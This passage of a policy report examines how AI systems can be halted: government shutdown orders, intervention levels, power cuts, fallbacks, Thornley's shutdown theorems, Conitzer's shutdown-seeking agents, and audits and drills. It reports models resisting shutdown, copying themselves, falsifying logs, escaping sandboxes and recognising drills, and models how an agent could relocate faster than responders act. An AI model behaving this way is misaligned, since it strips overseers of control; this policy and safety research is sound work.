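Developers have been least willing to stop when they would lose customers by doing so, and a government order is useful mainly in those cases. Even while objecting to the June order, Anthropic repeated that governments should be able to block unsafe releases through a fair and transparent legal process. Most of the dispute is therefore about how to keep this power from doing more harm than the systems it stops. *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (Frazier and Klaassen, 2026) warns that it remains "dangerously unclear" who would decide, what would be stopped, and when.

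#### Political abuse

A government could use a shutdown power to punish a company it dislikes. DW reports that the June order followed failed negotiations between Anthropic and the Trump administration over military and intelligence uses of the company's technology. The Pentagon had blacklisted Anthropic, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the export order as further proof that the blacklisting was right. This doesn't prove that the order was a punishment, since Amazon's finding was real. But without a standard for such orders, even an honest official can't show that politics played no part in the decision.

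Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer*, by a writer who supports AI oversight, makes the related complaint that companies can hardly plan for a policy that changes this quickly. Ten days before the order, the White House had chosen a voluntary system for reviewing new models and disclaimed any mandatory licensing. It then used what the writer considers the fastest and least accountable tool available.

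Supporters of a shutdown power reply that narrow triggers and a duty to try milder measures first would prevent abuse. Narrow triggers would help, but the federal bill's loss-of-control trigger is too vague to protect much against abuse. Its consultation requirement is also weak, because all three officials work for the same president. The bill also exempts the non-public information that companies submit from freedom-of-information laws, and it sets no deadline for the Secretary's report to Congress. Governments have good reasons to keep details of a security weakness secret, but that secrecy would make it hard for outsiders to tell a real emergency from a pretext.

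State officials have political interests. Newsom is widely expected to run for president, and California's attorney general sued OpenAI the week the panel's recommendations came out. Ideally, an official could order a shutdown only after an independent technical body had confirmed the facts. If there was no time to ask first, the official would have to obtain that confirmation within a day or two. Amodei's proposal included third-party assessment for this reason.

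#### Error

An honest government can also be wrong, and technical claims about AI are easy to misread. *The Fable Fiasco*, a critical commentary from the R Street Institute, a US think tank, argues that all software has vulnerabilities that need patching, and asks whether the government now has a kill switch for use "every time a vulnerability surfaces, regardless of who makes the claim". Companies would also be more reluctant to report weaknesses in one another's models if a report could take a partner's product off the market within hours.

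Developers and governments have no agreed scale for judging how serious a jailbreak is. After the suspension, Anthropic began drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The scale would score a jailbreak on how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little skill it takes to use, and how easily others could find it. Anthropic says Amazon's technique would score very low on added ability. A government could reasonably adopt such a scale, as long as the companies it might have to stop don't do all the scoring.

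Fast review is the usual response to the risk of a mistaken order. It protects the company and, under the basic rule, also lets the government act on weaker evidence. Suppose a worldwide suspension costs a company and its customers $20 million a day, and a dangerous system would do $10 billion of damage. If a mistaken order lasts 18 days, as the June order did, it costs $360 million, and the government should act only if the chance of danger is above about 3.5%. If a court could correct the mistake within two days, the cost would fall to $40 million and the threshold to about 0.4%.

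The review has to be independent to have this effect, because an official who has just shut down a famous product will be reluctant to admit a mistake five days later. An expiry date would help more. When an American federal judge issues a temporary restraining order without hearing the other side, the order normally lapses within 14 days unless the judge extends it. A shutdown order could lapse in the same way unless the government persuaded a judge to continue it.

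#### Harm to people who depend on the system

When a government stops a model, some of the losses fall on people who did nothing wrong. CEPA, a think tank that works on transatlantic relations, argues that the June order hurt security staff who were using the models to defend computer systems, and that it angered Europeans. Users had no warning and no time to move their work. Anthropic's other models stayed online, which limited the damage for many customers, but a company with only one strong model would have had nothing to offer them.

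The harm can also outlast the order. A Lawfare article describes a loss of trust among users worldwide that would be hard to repair. A Japanese company advertised a rival model as free from "the risk of export controls", and Palantir, an American defence contractor, encouraged customers to consider models with published weights that they could run themselves. Neither the developer nor the government can later cut off customers who run their own copies, so careless use of the shutdown power now will make it less effective in a real emergency.

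Advance notice, backup systems and measures short of a full stop would reduce these losses, and the federal bill mentions all of them. Before issuing each order, officials should also have to consider who depends on the system and what will happen to them. If Commerce had asked Anthropic how the company would comply, it would have quickly learned that an order about foreigners would cut off Americans too.

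#### Central control of computing

To be sure of stopping any dangerous system, a government would need to know what every large data centre was running and be able to cut off any of them. The same arrangement would let the government watch or close almost any business that depends on computers, and would give a foreign hacker a single target through which to disable much of the economy.

The federal bill avoids this by leaving the controls with each company. That seems right for the handful of developers it covers, which have known addresses and a lot to lose by disobeying. But the bill gives the government no new way to stop a copy held by a thief, a foreign state or an escaped agent. Unauthorised copies may justify some extra control over data centres, such as requiring their owners to disconnect particular machines when a court orders it. A permanent government-held switch would be much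 more dangerous, because its safety would depend on every future government having good intentions and secure computers.

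## Would a shutdown order actually stop the system?

Anthropic could obey the June 12 order because it controlled access to Fable 5. A company that had lost track of its agents or published its model's weights would have found it much harder to comply. Even when a shutdown is technically simple, it can be dangerous if a hospital depends on the system. A capable enough system might also try to prevent its own shutdown.

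### Levels at which someone can intervene

Feldgoise and colleagues sort the ways of stopping an AI system into levels, from the chips and buildings it runs on to the software through which it acts. Each level has one or more "intervention owners", the people or companies with the technical control to stop the system there. They may be neither its developer nor its owner. Most levels allow both narrow and broad stops. The table applies this approach to four levels.

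| Level | Who usually holds the control | Narrow stop | Broad stop | Incident it suits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software that lets agents act | The business using the agent, or its software supplier | Revoke one agent's credentials | Disable every agent the business runs | An agent misusing access that someone gave it |
| Model access | The developer, or a cloud company that offers the model | Close one customer's account | Withdraw the model from everyone | Misuse by a customer, or a fault in the model |
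| Network | Cloud companies, data centre operators, internet providers | Block one address | Disconnect a whole data centre | An agent attacking other organisations' computers |
| Hardware and power | Data centre operators; utilities, for the grid supply | Switch off one chip | Cut power to the whole site | A system on known machines that nobody can stop in other ways |

Homeland Security News Wire's *AI Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* explains that a model's harness is the software that connects it to files, accounts and tools. A stop at this level can be very precise. In IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated*, an executive at the security company DigiCert recommends giving each agent its own identity, so that staff can revoke one agent's access and leave the others working. TechRadar's *Why kill switches won’t contain AI incidents*, an opinion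 piece by an executive at a software company, argues that large organisations run thousands of connected models and agents, and that stopping all of them because of one could do more damage than the incident.

This level is weak because staff can revoke only the access they know about. Eurasia Review's *How We Will Know We Have Lost Control Of AI* describes a hypothetical case in which an officer suspends a system's authority to redirect military shipments. The main screen confirms the order, but the system had delegated some of the work to a second agent, which keeps issuing changes through another service.

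Cutting off access to the model can stop many copies of an agent at once. Suppose an agent has copied its harness, but not the model's weights, to 50 servers around the world. All 50 copies still have to send their requests to the developer's model, so the developer can disable them together by refusing those requests. If the developer can't tell them apart from ordinary customers' requests, it has to withdraw the model from everyone.

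A network stop works even when nobody understands what the agent is doing. According to Gulf News' *AI's kill switch*, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre published guidance in August 2026 saying that emergency controls may need to restrict network access and break the links between agents and the machines running their models. AISI did something similar in the test described earlier, where agents took unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. According to Eurasia Review, AISI detected unusual data transfers on July 28, then ended the runs and isolated the machines within an hour. The stop was quick and narrow, but AISI was running the test and knew which machines to isolate.

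Switching off hardware can stop more instances than intended. In the earlier example of a company with 100,000 chips, each group of eight chips runs 100 instances, so switching off one chip would stop all 100 even if only one instance was misbehaving. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) lists chip kill switches among possible controls, along with limits on interconnects, the links through which chips exchange data. A strict enough limit could prevent chips from running a large model together but leave them usable for smaller jobs.

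An official therefore needs a lot of information before ordering a stop. Feldgoise and colleagues recommend that officials ask where the incident is coming from, what the least disruptive way to halt it is, who controls that mechanism, and how anyone will verify that it worked. If a customer is using a hosted model to attack people, the developer may be able to answer most of these questions from its account records in minutes. If an agent has escaped without its operator's knowledge, finding the source alone may take days, as it did after the attack on Hugging Face. Officials may then have to combine several broad stops.

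### Could the authorities cut the power?

*Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), a white paper from Brown University, concludes that neither federal nor state officials in the United States could lawfully cut power to an AI system fast enough if it escaped its operator's control.

They treat a power cut as the last of six steps. The first five are detection; voluntary disconnection and revocation of credentials; shutdown of the model by its developer; shutdown of the site by its operator; and compulsory disconnection from the network. The fifth may require many private companies to cooperate, and a single missed connection could let the agent carry on.

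All these steps could fail in a fairly ordinary case. Colgan and colleagues imagine a mid-sized firm that licenses a frontier model, trains it further for commercial cyber operations, and runs it in rented space at a data centre. The resulting agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including utilities and hospital systems. It creates credentials that nobody has a complete list of and sends the firm falsified logs, so the firm notices nothing wrong. The original model's developer can't stop the agent because the licence gives it no control over the modified model or the machines running it.

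Somebody at the data centre could still switch off those machines. If the operator refused, officials would have to go to court, which Colgan and colleagues consider the realistic route to a compulsory shutdown. They call cutting power from the grid "at best a weak backstop" and identify five ways an order to do so could fail, including that the agent may be hard to find, that the site may have backup power, and several legal and institutional uncertainties.

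Finding the agent is difficult partly because running a model takes far less computing power than training it, so many small sites could run a model that only a few very large ones could have produced. The location of a company's own software also may not show where the model is running. TechRadar gives the example of a European business that moves its AI work to Frankfurt but still uses a model hosted elsewhere.

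Even at the right site, cutting the grid connection may not turn anything off. Data centres kept running on backup power in two recent events in which they lost their grid connection, according to Colgan and colleagues. Gottlieb, in *Data Centers and Outages*, a personal newsletter that cites Virginia's environmental regulator, describes a 2025 substation fire after which data centres used backup power for several days. Some new sites will hardly need the grid. Axios' *Cracks appear in the vision of off-grid AI data centers* (2026) reports that one research firm tracks 12 projects, with about 10.6 gigawatts of announced capacity, whose main supply will be on site. A smaller off-grid data centre in Virginia ran on diesel generators when its gas turbines failed for 24 hours in July.

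Cutting power to a whole data centre would also stop every other customer's work there. A one-gigawatt data centre uses as much power as a city the size of Boston, according to an energy executive quoted in Fortune's *AI's volatile power demand is damaging its own data centers* (2026). Swings in its demand already strain the equipment connected to it, and cutting off the whole site at once would cause a bigger shock.

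Then there is the question of speed. Let *D* be the time it takes people to detect an agent, *S* the time it takes them to obtain and carry out a shutdown order, and *R* the time the agent needs to restart somewhere else. Cutting the power can work only if

*D* + *S* < *R*.

An agent that had its own one-terabyte weights could send them over an ordinary one-gigabit connection in about two hours and 13 minutes. If the agent had suitable hardware waiting, a court order that took until the next morning would come too late. That condition is hard to meet for a large model today, so *R* may well be days or longer. Colgan and colleagues accept that a power cut is unlikely to work against an agent that can re-establish itself faster than people can respond.

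Cutting the power is still a useful backstop because it may work when the software controls have all failed for the same reason. A technician who opens a circuit breaker by hand doesn't depend on that software. Suppose an operator has four software controls, each with a one in ten chance of failing. If the failures are independent, all four will fail together only once in 10,000 incidents. But if in one incident in 100 the agent uses a stolen administrator's account to disable all four, the chance of a complete failure is at least 1%. Colgan and colleagues make the same point about people, since a capable system could deceive or coerce those who would order a shutdown.

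The best person to give that job to is probably the data centre's operator, who can switch off the backup generators as well as the grid supply. Colgan and colleagues complain that current policy proposals concentrate on who should decide to stop a system and neglect how anyone would carry out the decision. A government could fix part of this cheaply by agreeing with each large operator in advance whom to call and which machines that person can isolate. (How to test such arrangements is a matter for the next section.)

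### Why nobody can recall published weights

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it can no longer shut down every copy of the model. Closing accounts or shutting down the developer's servers has no effect on copies that people have already downloaded. The developer and hosting companies can remove the weights from their websites, but this only prevents new downloads from those sites.

Asking people to delete their copies would not be enough either. If 10,000 people had downloaded a model and 99.9% of them complied, ten copies would remain, and any of their owners could publish the model again. A built-in expiry date or a remote off switch wouldn't solve the problem, because whoever holds the weights can change the software that runs them. A developer could train the model to refuse dangerous requests, but the holder can retrain it.

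The other levels still exist, but somebody would have to use them separately for each copy. A cloud company could refuse to run the model, and an internet provider could disconnect a server that was attacking people. But a small enough model can run on a laptop at home. A security executive quoted in ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’* points out that AI now runs on phones, laptops and company networks, so anyone who wanted to shut it all down would first have to find it.

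The developer therefore has to make its shutdown decision before it publishes the weights. It can release a hosted model on moderate evidence of safety and suspend it if something goes wrong. Once the weights are published, *L* in the basic rule includes all the harm any copy might do later, as people find new uses for the model and new ways around its safeguards. A developer should require much stronger evidence before publishing a powerful model's weights than before offering the model as a service.

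However, a business with its own copy of a published model can keep working when the developer fails or a government orders the hosted version offline. This may be a good reason to publish a weaker model that could do little damage.

### When stopping the system is dangerous

Some systems may be easy to switch off but hard to do without. According to ITPro, smaller companies are at greater risk from a sudden shutdown because they are more likely to depend on the same few frontier models. A business can tolerate a delay in answering customers' emails, but if a hospital uses a model to set medication doses, losing it could harm patients within hours. The Indian Express' *What is a kill switch, and why is it hard to build* (2026) adds that power grids and financial systems are highly interconnected, so a failure in one place can spread.

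The basic rule shows why this is a safety problem as well as an inconvenience. In the earlier example, possible damage of $10 billion and a $50 million cost for a mistaken suspension gave a threshold of 0.5%. Now suppose that hospitals have come to depend on the system, so a mistaken suspension would cause harm to patients and other losses equivalent to $2 billion. The threshold rises to 2 / (2 + 10), or about 17%. The operator might reasonably leave the system running despite a 10% chance that it was dangerous, because nobody had prepared the hospitals to work without it.

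One proposal would require AI providers to prepare and test a safe fallback for every important use of their systems. This could be an older and weaker model that people have more reason to trust, or a procedure that uses no AI. Regulators already require hospitals to keep backup generators, which is a similar rule. If a fallback brought the cost of a mistaken suspension back to $50 million, the threshold would return to 0.5%.

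Suppose a developer learns that instances of its newest model may be colluding in a cyberattack. Many companies use the model to defend their networks. The developer notifies them and sends their requests to its previous model, with instructions it has already adapted and tested for that model. Each company brings in security staff to make up for the weaker model. Once the developer has fixed the fault, it moves the companies back to the newest model.

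How quickly a suspended model needs a replacement depends on its use. A company that uses it to sort invoices can wait a day, but a system that controls a moving vehicle may need one within seconds. Only the most urgent uses need spare chips with the fallback model already loaded. For the rest, the provider can load the fallback onto the chips that the suspended model was using, unless those machines are compromised.

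Providers are unlikely to maintain enough tested fallbacks voluntarily, because they would pay for them while much of the benefit in a disaster would go to other people. A rule requiring them should probably cover only high-stakes uses, since a tested replacement for every chatbot would be expensive and achieve little.

An older model used as a fallback may share the fault that led to the shutdown, such as a weakness to the same jailbreak. If people came to distrust several generations of models, the last trusted one might be too weak for the job. Hospital staff could also forget how to work without AI. People therefore have to use the fallback at least occasionally to be confident that it will work.

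### The shutdown problem

A system might also act to prevent its own shutdown. In experiments, models have sometimes interfered with attempts to switch them off, and Semafor's *US lawmakers propose AI ‘kill switch’ bill* reports that models have tried to copy themselves, hide their motives and disable the switch. Axios notes that researchers don't yet know whether people could stop a system designed to evade them.

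Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, asks whether developers could build an agent that doesn't resist in the first place. He wants an agent with three properties:

1. It shuts down when someone presses a shutdown button.
2. It doesn't try to prevent or cause the pressing of the button.
3. Otherwise, it pursues its goals competently.

Any two of these are fairly easy to combine. A program that does nothing useful won't interfere with the button, and MuZero, an AI system that plays games, is competent but doesn't know that anyone could switch it off. The difficulty comes with agents that understand they can be shut down and can affect whether it happens. When Thornley writes that an agent "wants" or "prefers" something, he means only that it acts as if it did.

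#### What the theorems show

The First Theorem links an agent's preferences about shutdown to what it does about the shutdown button. Suppose there is a 50% chance that someone will press the button if the agent leaves it alone. The agent can lower that chance to 10% by trying to block the button, or raise it to 90% by trying to get someone to press it. If the agent prefers to keep running, it will try to block the button, because that raises its chance of continuing to run from 50% to 90%. If it prefers to be shut down, it will try to get the button pressed. It reliably leaves the button alone only if it has no preference either way.

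The Second Theorem shows how hard it is for a useful agent to have no preference. For example, an agent whose job is to discover facts may run for a short or long time, and in either case it finds between zero and five facts. To be useful, it should prefer more facts to fewer when the running time is the same.

Suppose the agent doesn't care whether it finds three facts in a short run or three in a long one. It prefers four facts in a long run to three in a long run, so it must also prefer four in a long run to three in a short one. It therefore has a reason to prevent an early shutdown whenever doing so would get it the fourth fact. There are 36 ways to pair a short run with a long one, and the agent can lack a preference in at most six of them. In the rest, it has a reason to care whether the shutdown button is pressed.

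The Third Theorem concerns patience, meaning willingness to give up some success now for more later. Suppose the agent would rather find 101 facts tomorrow than 50 today. Suppose also that it doesn't care whether it shuts down at once or spends a day finding nothing and then shuts down. Write each possible future as a list of the facts found each day, followed by shutdown. The agent's preferences are then

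(0, 101, shutdown) ≻ (50, 0, shutdown) ~ (50, shutdown),

where ≻ means "is preferred to" and ~ means "is as good as". The agent therefore prefers the first future to the last. It would give up all 50 of today's facts, and spend the day preventing tomorrow's shutdown, in order to find 101 facts tomorrow. A more patient agent would sacrifice even more. This is a problem for developers because patience is also what makes an agent good at long tasks.

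#### What they assume

None of this proves that current models will resist shutdown. The theorems apply to agents that meet certain conditions, and a language model's choices may be too inconsistent to meet them. For each of the main conditions, the table gives Thornley's view of whether developers could solve the problem by building an agent that violates it.

| Condition | Theorems | What it means | Would breaking it help? |
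|---|---|---|---|
| Backward Induction | First | The agent thinks at least one step ahead | An agent that didn't could hardly be useful |
| Better Chances | First | It prefers a higher chance of the outcome it likes better | Without this it couldn't act sensibly under uncertainty |
| Indifference between Indifference-Shifted Lotteries | First | Moving probability between equally good outcomes makes no difference to it | It's hard to see how |
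| Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation | First | It has no objection to interfering with the button as such | Only as part of a solution |
| Transitivity | All | If it prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C | It's hard to see how |
| Option Set Independence | All | Its preference between two options doesn't depend on what else is available | Some promise, but a known design of this kind has several faults |
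| Completeness | Second, Third | It can rank any two options or treats them as exactly equal | Possibly; Thornley is exploring this |
| Patience | Third | It will give up some success now for more later | Yes, but it makes the agent less useful |

The First Theorem also assumes that interfering with the button takes no time or effort. In practice it takes both, which might deter an agent. Thornley responds with the Third Theorem, which shows that a patient agent will often interfere anyway. That theorem also assumes that the agent cares only about how well it does at each step and when the shutdown comes.

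Training an agent to dislike interfering with its shutdown button is an obvious solution, but it could fail in two ways. A developer could put the agent in a test where it can block someone's access to the button, and reward it for not doing so. The agent might learn to avoid only that method, and still use misleading arguments, build a decoy button or get another agent to interfere. Its dislike might also be too weak to outweigh an unusually good opportunity. According to Thornley, nobody understands these systems well enough to rule out either problem.

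Breaking Completeness is more promising. People often can't rank two options, such as two very different careers, and a slightly higher salary in one doesn't settle the choice. An agent might similarly have no preference between any short run and any long one, even if the long one offered a few more facts. It would then have no reason to give anything up for a longer run, but could still prefer more facts to fewer in runs of the same length. The difficulty is training a capable agent to keep this pattern in situations its developers never tested.

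Thornley found no condition that developers could clearly break while keeping the agent both useful and willing to shut down. He treats the theorems as a guide to where a solution might lie, since any agent that leaves the shutdown button alone must break at least one of their conditions. The theorems are also a reason for caution about where the industry is heading, because developers want agents that can work on a task for weeks, and such agents will probably need to be more patient.

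### Systems that try to shut themselves down

*Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (Conitzer, International Association for Safe and Ethical AI conference, 2026) proposes making shutdown the agent's main goal. This gives up Thornley's second property, because the agent will try to cause its own shutdown. Its secondary goal is to be helpful, so a weak agent that couldn't switch itself off would do useful work. An agent that became dangerously capable would switch itself off before doing anything else.

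The agent would run inside two sandboxes, one within the other. The inner one is deliberately weak, so that any ability the agent's developers fear would also be enough to break out of it. The outer one is as strong as the developers can make it. A simple button between the two shuts the agent down.

For example, developers might worry that an agent whose main goal is to be shut down could gain unrestricted access to the internet. They could set up a web page that shuts the agent down as soon as it visits, and tell the agent about the page. Once the agent got online, visiting that page would be the easiest way to achieve its goal. If the developers feared manipulation, they could add puzzles about people's beliefs and intentions that shut the agent down when solved and were easier than manipulating a real person.

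Conitzer sets out the assumptions under which this would prevent anyone from creating a dangerous system. Suppose we could measure ability on a single scale, with danger beginning at 100 (his version allows for many different abilities). The developers would have to build an inner sandbox that an agent could escape at a lower score, such as 80. They would have to test an agent scoring between 80 and 100 before building a stronger one. That agent would have to press the button immediately, and the developers would then have to stop building stronger agents.

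If a company went straight from an agent with a score of 70 to one with 110, the first warning would come from an agent that was already dangerous. The developers also have to anticipate every dangerous ability, since the agent can't use an ability to escape unless they have provided an exit for it.

The hardest part may be ensuring that the agent pursues shutdown in the intended way. It could build other AI systems to make sure nobody ever turned it on again, or delay while it arranged better conditions for its plan. Conitzer would limit this by asking the agent to stop quickly and with little effect on the world, but he concedes that such instructions are hard to specify. A language model also doesn't simply pursue whatever goal someone gives it, and one that had learned in training to complete every task might finish its secondary goal before shutting down. An agent that can't reach the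 button might decide that the surest way to be switched off is to frighten people into doing it.

The agent could also waste time looking for a way out, though Conitzer thinks a well-designed one would soon give up and do its work. A more serious concern is that people may come to depend on the agent before it finds a way out. Suppose a system has run hospitals reliably for ten years and then discovers how to shut itself down. If a newly published discovery made this possible, older models might be able to do the same, which would make them poor fallbacks. Conitzer therefore wants ways out that an agent will find either immediately or never.

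He presents the idea as one tool among several, and it could usefully supplement other safeguards in a sealed test. But it depends on developers treating a shutdown as a reason to stop. They would be tempted to strengthen the inner sandbox a little and turn the agent back on, much as OpenAI resumed its cyber tests in July 2026.

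## How can a shutdown policy be tested and audited?

Auditing a policy is worthwhile only if some possible set of records would prove that the company had broken it. Few of the developers' clauses on halting are definite enough for that. For example, xAI says that it "may" shut down a dangerous system, so it would comply with that clause even if it left every system running.

### What the policy has to specify

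A good trigger is an event that two people reading the same logs would agree happened. "An agent connects to an address outside its approved list" meets this standard, but "an agent behaves unsafely" doesn't. The policy also has to name the person who decides and a deputy with the same authority. In O'Brien and colleagues' Model D scenario, the chief executive and the head of security were both asleep when the model went wrong.

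The policy also needs a maximum time for stopping the system, measured from when the triggering event happens. Otherwise a company could take months to notice an incident, as Anthropic did with its models' break-ins, then stop the system five minutes later and claim to have met its limit. An auditor who knows when an event happened and when staff noticed it can tell whether detection or response was slow.

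The order in which parts of the system are stopped matters because queued payments can keep going out after the agents that prepared them have stopped. Users need a fallback they have practised. Records have to be kept where the agents can't alter them, or a misbehaving agent could erase the evidence. The company should write its restart conditions before any suspension, while nobody is losing money by waiting.

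The table is a complete entry for an invented service whose agents pay suppliers on behalf of 300 client companies.

| Part of the policy | Entry |
|---|---|
| What it covers | Up to 2,000 agents, any agents they start, and the program that sends their payments to the bank |
| Triggers | An agent uses a credential or address outside its approved list; more than 1 in 1,000 payments in an hour go to an account that doesn't match the supplier's record; or monitoring fails for five minutes |
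| Who decides | The operations lead on duty, named on a rota. The security lead on duty takes over after five minutes without an answer. Neither needs permission |
| Time limit | Software holds all payments within one minute of a trigger. If nobody has ruled out a real fault after ten minutes, it suspends the agents. All of them must have stopped by minute 15 |
| Order of stopping | Hold the payment queue and ask the bank to hold recent payments; block new agents; revoke credentials; save each agent's state and end it |
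| Fallback for users | Clients' staff approve urgent payments on the bank's website, from a list that the service updates every hour. Each client practises this twice a year |
| Records | The times of the event, the alert, the decision and the last action; who decided and why; the agents' transcripts and the contents of the queue. All of this stays for five years in storage that nobody can edit |
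| Restart conditions | Staff have repaired the cause or shown that the alarm was false. They have matched every payment since the last clean check with the bank's records. The system passes a replay of the incident and a new drill, and a reviewer from outside the team signs. Only 100 agents run on the first day |
| If it stays off | After 30 days the board decides whether to extend the suspension, and records its reasons |

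The figures are invented, and a real company would set them by weighing false shutdowns against missed ones. An auditor could check most of the entry without understanding the model. For example, they could search three months of bank records for every hour in which more than 1 in 1,000 payments went to the wrong account, and record a breach for any such hour without a matching suspension. They could also phone the deputy at 3 a.m. on a Sunday to check that the deputy can be reached outside working hours.

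### What drills can measure

A shutdown drill begins with a staged trigger and ends when someone has confirmed, from outside the system, that nothing is still running. If the procedure fails with probability *p* each time, the chance of getting through *n* independent drills without a failure is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record is the one that makes this chance 5%:

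(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*.

This is the same rule that applied earlier to test runs without an attack. The table shows how slowly the evidence builds up.

| Drills | Failures | Failure rate is below (95% confidence) |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0 | About 10% |
| 300 | 0 | About 1% |
| 300 | 1 | About 1.6% |
| 3,000 | 0 | About 0.1% |

A company that holds one drill a month needs two and a half years to complete 30 drills and 25 years to complete 300. By then it will have replaced the model and most of the software that the early drills tested.

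Testing the parts separately helps a little, because software can send a stop command to a test agent thousands of times, while drills that wake people at night have to be rare. But if the command passes all 3,000 of its tests and the staff pass all 30 of their drills, the company still can't claim a failure rate much below 10% for the whole procedure, because it has so little evidence about the staff.

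The drills also have to be independent. If a company runs 300 automated drills in one night on the same servers, they all run under the same conditions. If the stop command relies on an administrator's password that expires the next morning, the command would fail from then on, and none of the 300 drills would have revealed the problem.

OpenAI reports that a system called Control Room can halt further output from research workloads within 35 seconds of a stop command. It works from inside the infrastructure that runs the models, so it doesn't depend on each research project having its own off switch. The steps before the stop are allowed much more time. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives OpenAI's target of issuing an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring picks up something worrying, followed by another 30 minutes for checking the alert.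 An incident that used both allowances in full would last about an hour, and the stop itself would take about 1% of that time. An auditor should therefore ask how long the whole procedure takes. OpenAI also estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power used by the work it monitors.

Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that OpenAI also tested its new monitoring by replaying the records of the Hugging Face attack. In the replay, the alert came about 30 minutes after the agents had escaped their sandbox and more than 30 hours before they reached Hugging Face. But OpenAI built this monitoring after studying that attack, so a fairer test would use attacks that outsiders had written and the monitoring team had never seen.

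On September 20, an agent in training escaped past a network filter. This was closer to a fair test because nobody had planned it. Monitoring flagged the escape within 15 minutes, and a person began to review the alert three minutes later. If staff had then used their full 30 minutes before giving the stop command, the run would have ended about 49 minutes after the escape. That would have been fast enough at Hugging Face, where the agents needed hours to gain administrator-level access, but far too slow at Knight Capital. By the formula above, one success in one real incident rules out only failure rates above 95%.

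### What drills cannot show

A drill normally stops the agents on the operator's list, but in a real emergency the worst agent may be unlisted. An assessor can test whether staff would find such an agent by hiding harmless ones in the network. If the assessor hides 20 and the staff stop 18, the staff have missed one in ten. They could miss a larger share in a real emergency, because an agent that is trying to hide may be harder to find than a planted one.

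Staff also feel more pressure in a real shutdown than in a drill. Suspending the payment agents in a drill does almost no harm, but suspending them for real on the last working day of the month could leave 300 companies unable to pay their suppliers. A person who has pressed the button promptly in 30 drills may still hesitate to do that. Occasional unannounced drills on a small part of the live service would be more realistic, though they would inconvenience some customers.

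The model may also behave differently in a drill than in a real shutdown. An agent that stops in a drill may have recognised the drill, and an agent with nothing at stake has little reason to resist. Repeating the same drill won't solve this problem, since even a thousand successful shutdowns of a cooperative agent are weak evidence of how an uncooperative one would respond.

A developer's internal drills leave out the other companies it would need in a serious emergency. Someone should phone the data centre a few times a year and ask the operator to isolate a particular machine, partly to check the phone number, which may well be out of date.

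### How refineries test their emergency shutdowns

A refinery's emergency shutdown system may go unused for years. In a simple system, a sensor detects high pressure and a controller closes a valve to cut off the flow. The valve is normally open, so it can seize up without anyone noticing. The international standard for these systems, IEC 61511, therefore requires periodic proof tests that follow a written procedure and cover everything from the sensor to the valve.

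Suppose hidden faults arise λ times a year, and a test every *T* years finds and repairs them. A fault begins, on average, halfway between two tests. As long as faults are rare compared with tests, the chance that the system is broken when someone needs it is about

λ*T* / 2.

If a valve seizes up once in 50 years on average and the refinery tests it every year, the chance that it will be stuck when needed is 0.02 × 1 / 2, or 1%. A stop command for AI agents probably breaks much more often, because engineers keep changing the software, servers and passwords around it. If it breaks once a year on average, monthly drills leave about a 4% chance that it won't work in an emergency, and weekly drills about 1%.

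Fully closing an industrial plant's emergency shutdown valve stops production, so operators often test the valve by moving it only part of the way. This shows that the valve isn't stuck, but not that it would close tightly. An AI company could similarly end 1% of its agents every week and check that they stop. Suppose that the shutdown system develops one fault a year on average, that this partial drill finds 80% of faults, and that only a yearly full drill finds the rest. The system would then have about a 10% chance of failing in an emergency, almost all of it from faults that the weekly drill can't detect, so frequent partial drills are a poor substitute for occasional full ones.

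The standard grades shutdown systems by how often they would fail when needed. The lowest grade allows a failure rate between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10, and the next one between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100. Thirty drills without a failure would barely support a claim to the lowest grade.

Refineries also have two advantages that AI companies lack. Thousands of similar valves are in service, so engineers have a good idea of how often they fail, and a valve can't recognise a test, as an AI system might. AI companies should at least repeat their drills after every major change to the model or its software, since results from the old version may no longer apply.

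### What the rules require

Most existing rules require a way to stop a system but little proof that it works. For example, Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires makers of high-risk systems to give human overseers a stop button or a similar procedure that brings the system to a halt "in a safe state". That wording sensibly covers systems that are dangerous to stop abruptly, but the article sets no time limit for stopping and doesn't require drills.

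One provision of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's (NIST) voluntary framework for managing AI risks calls for mechanisms to "supersede, disengage, or deactivate" systems whose results are inconsistent with their intended use. It also expects organisations to assign responsibility for this and to make sure that the people responsible understand their role. An auditor could interview those people to check that they do.

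Fraunhofer IAIS, a German research institute, sets out the most detailed requirements in its guideline for designing trustworthy AI. Under the guideline, developers should work out in advance when they might have to shut down all or part of a system. The scenarios include physical injury and violations of personal rights, such as discrimination that nobody can fix immediately. For each scenario, the developer records the reasons for the shutdown, its priority, who carries it out and how, ways to make up for the outage, and the likely effect on people. The developer also compares the harm from stopping with the harm from continuing. These requirements cover much of the sample entry, but the list for each scenario doesn't include a time limit or restart conditions.

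California policymakers have moved away from requiring developers to be able to shut down their models. SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed, would have required developers to build this capability before they began training a covered model. Jackson reports in *California Needs AI Law to Protect from 'Irreversible Harms,' Experts Say* that the governor's expert report of June 2025 kept the bill's whistleblower protections but did not mention a kill switch. An analysis by the California State Assembly describes a July 2025 draft of SB 53 in which shutdown was "a disclosure requirement only", so a developer would not have needed the technical ability to stop its model.

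The same draft included annual outside audits of whether developers followed their own safety protocols. Such an audit is only as strict as the protocol, so a developer with a clause like xAI's would pass every year, while one with a 15-minute limit might fail.

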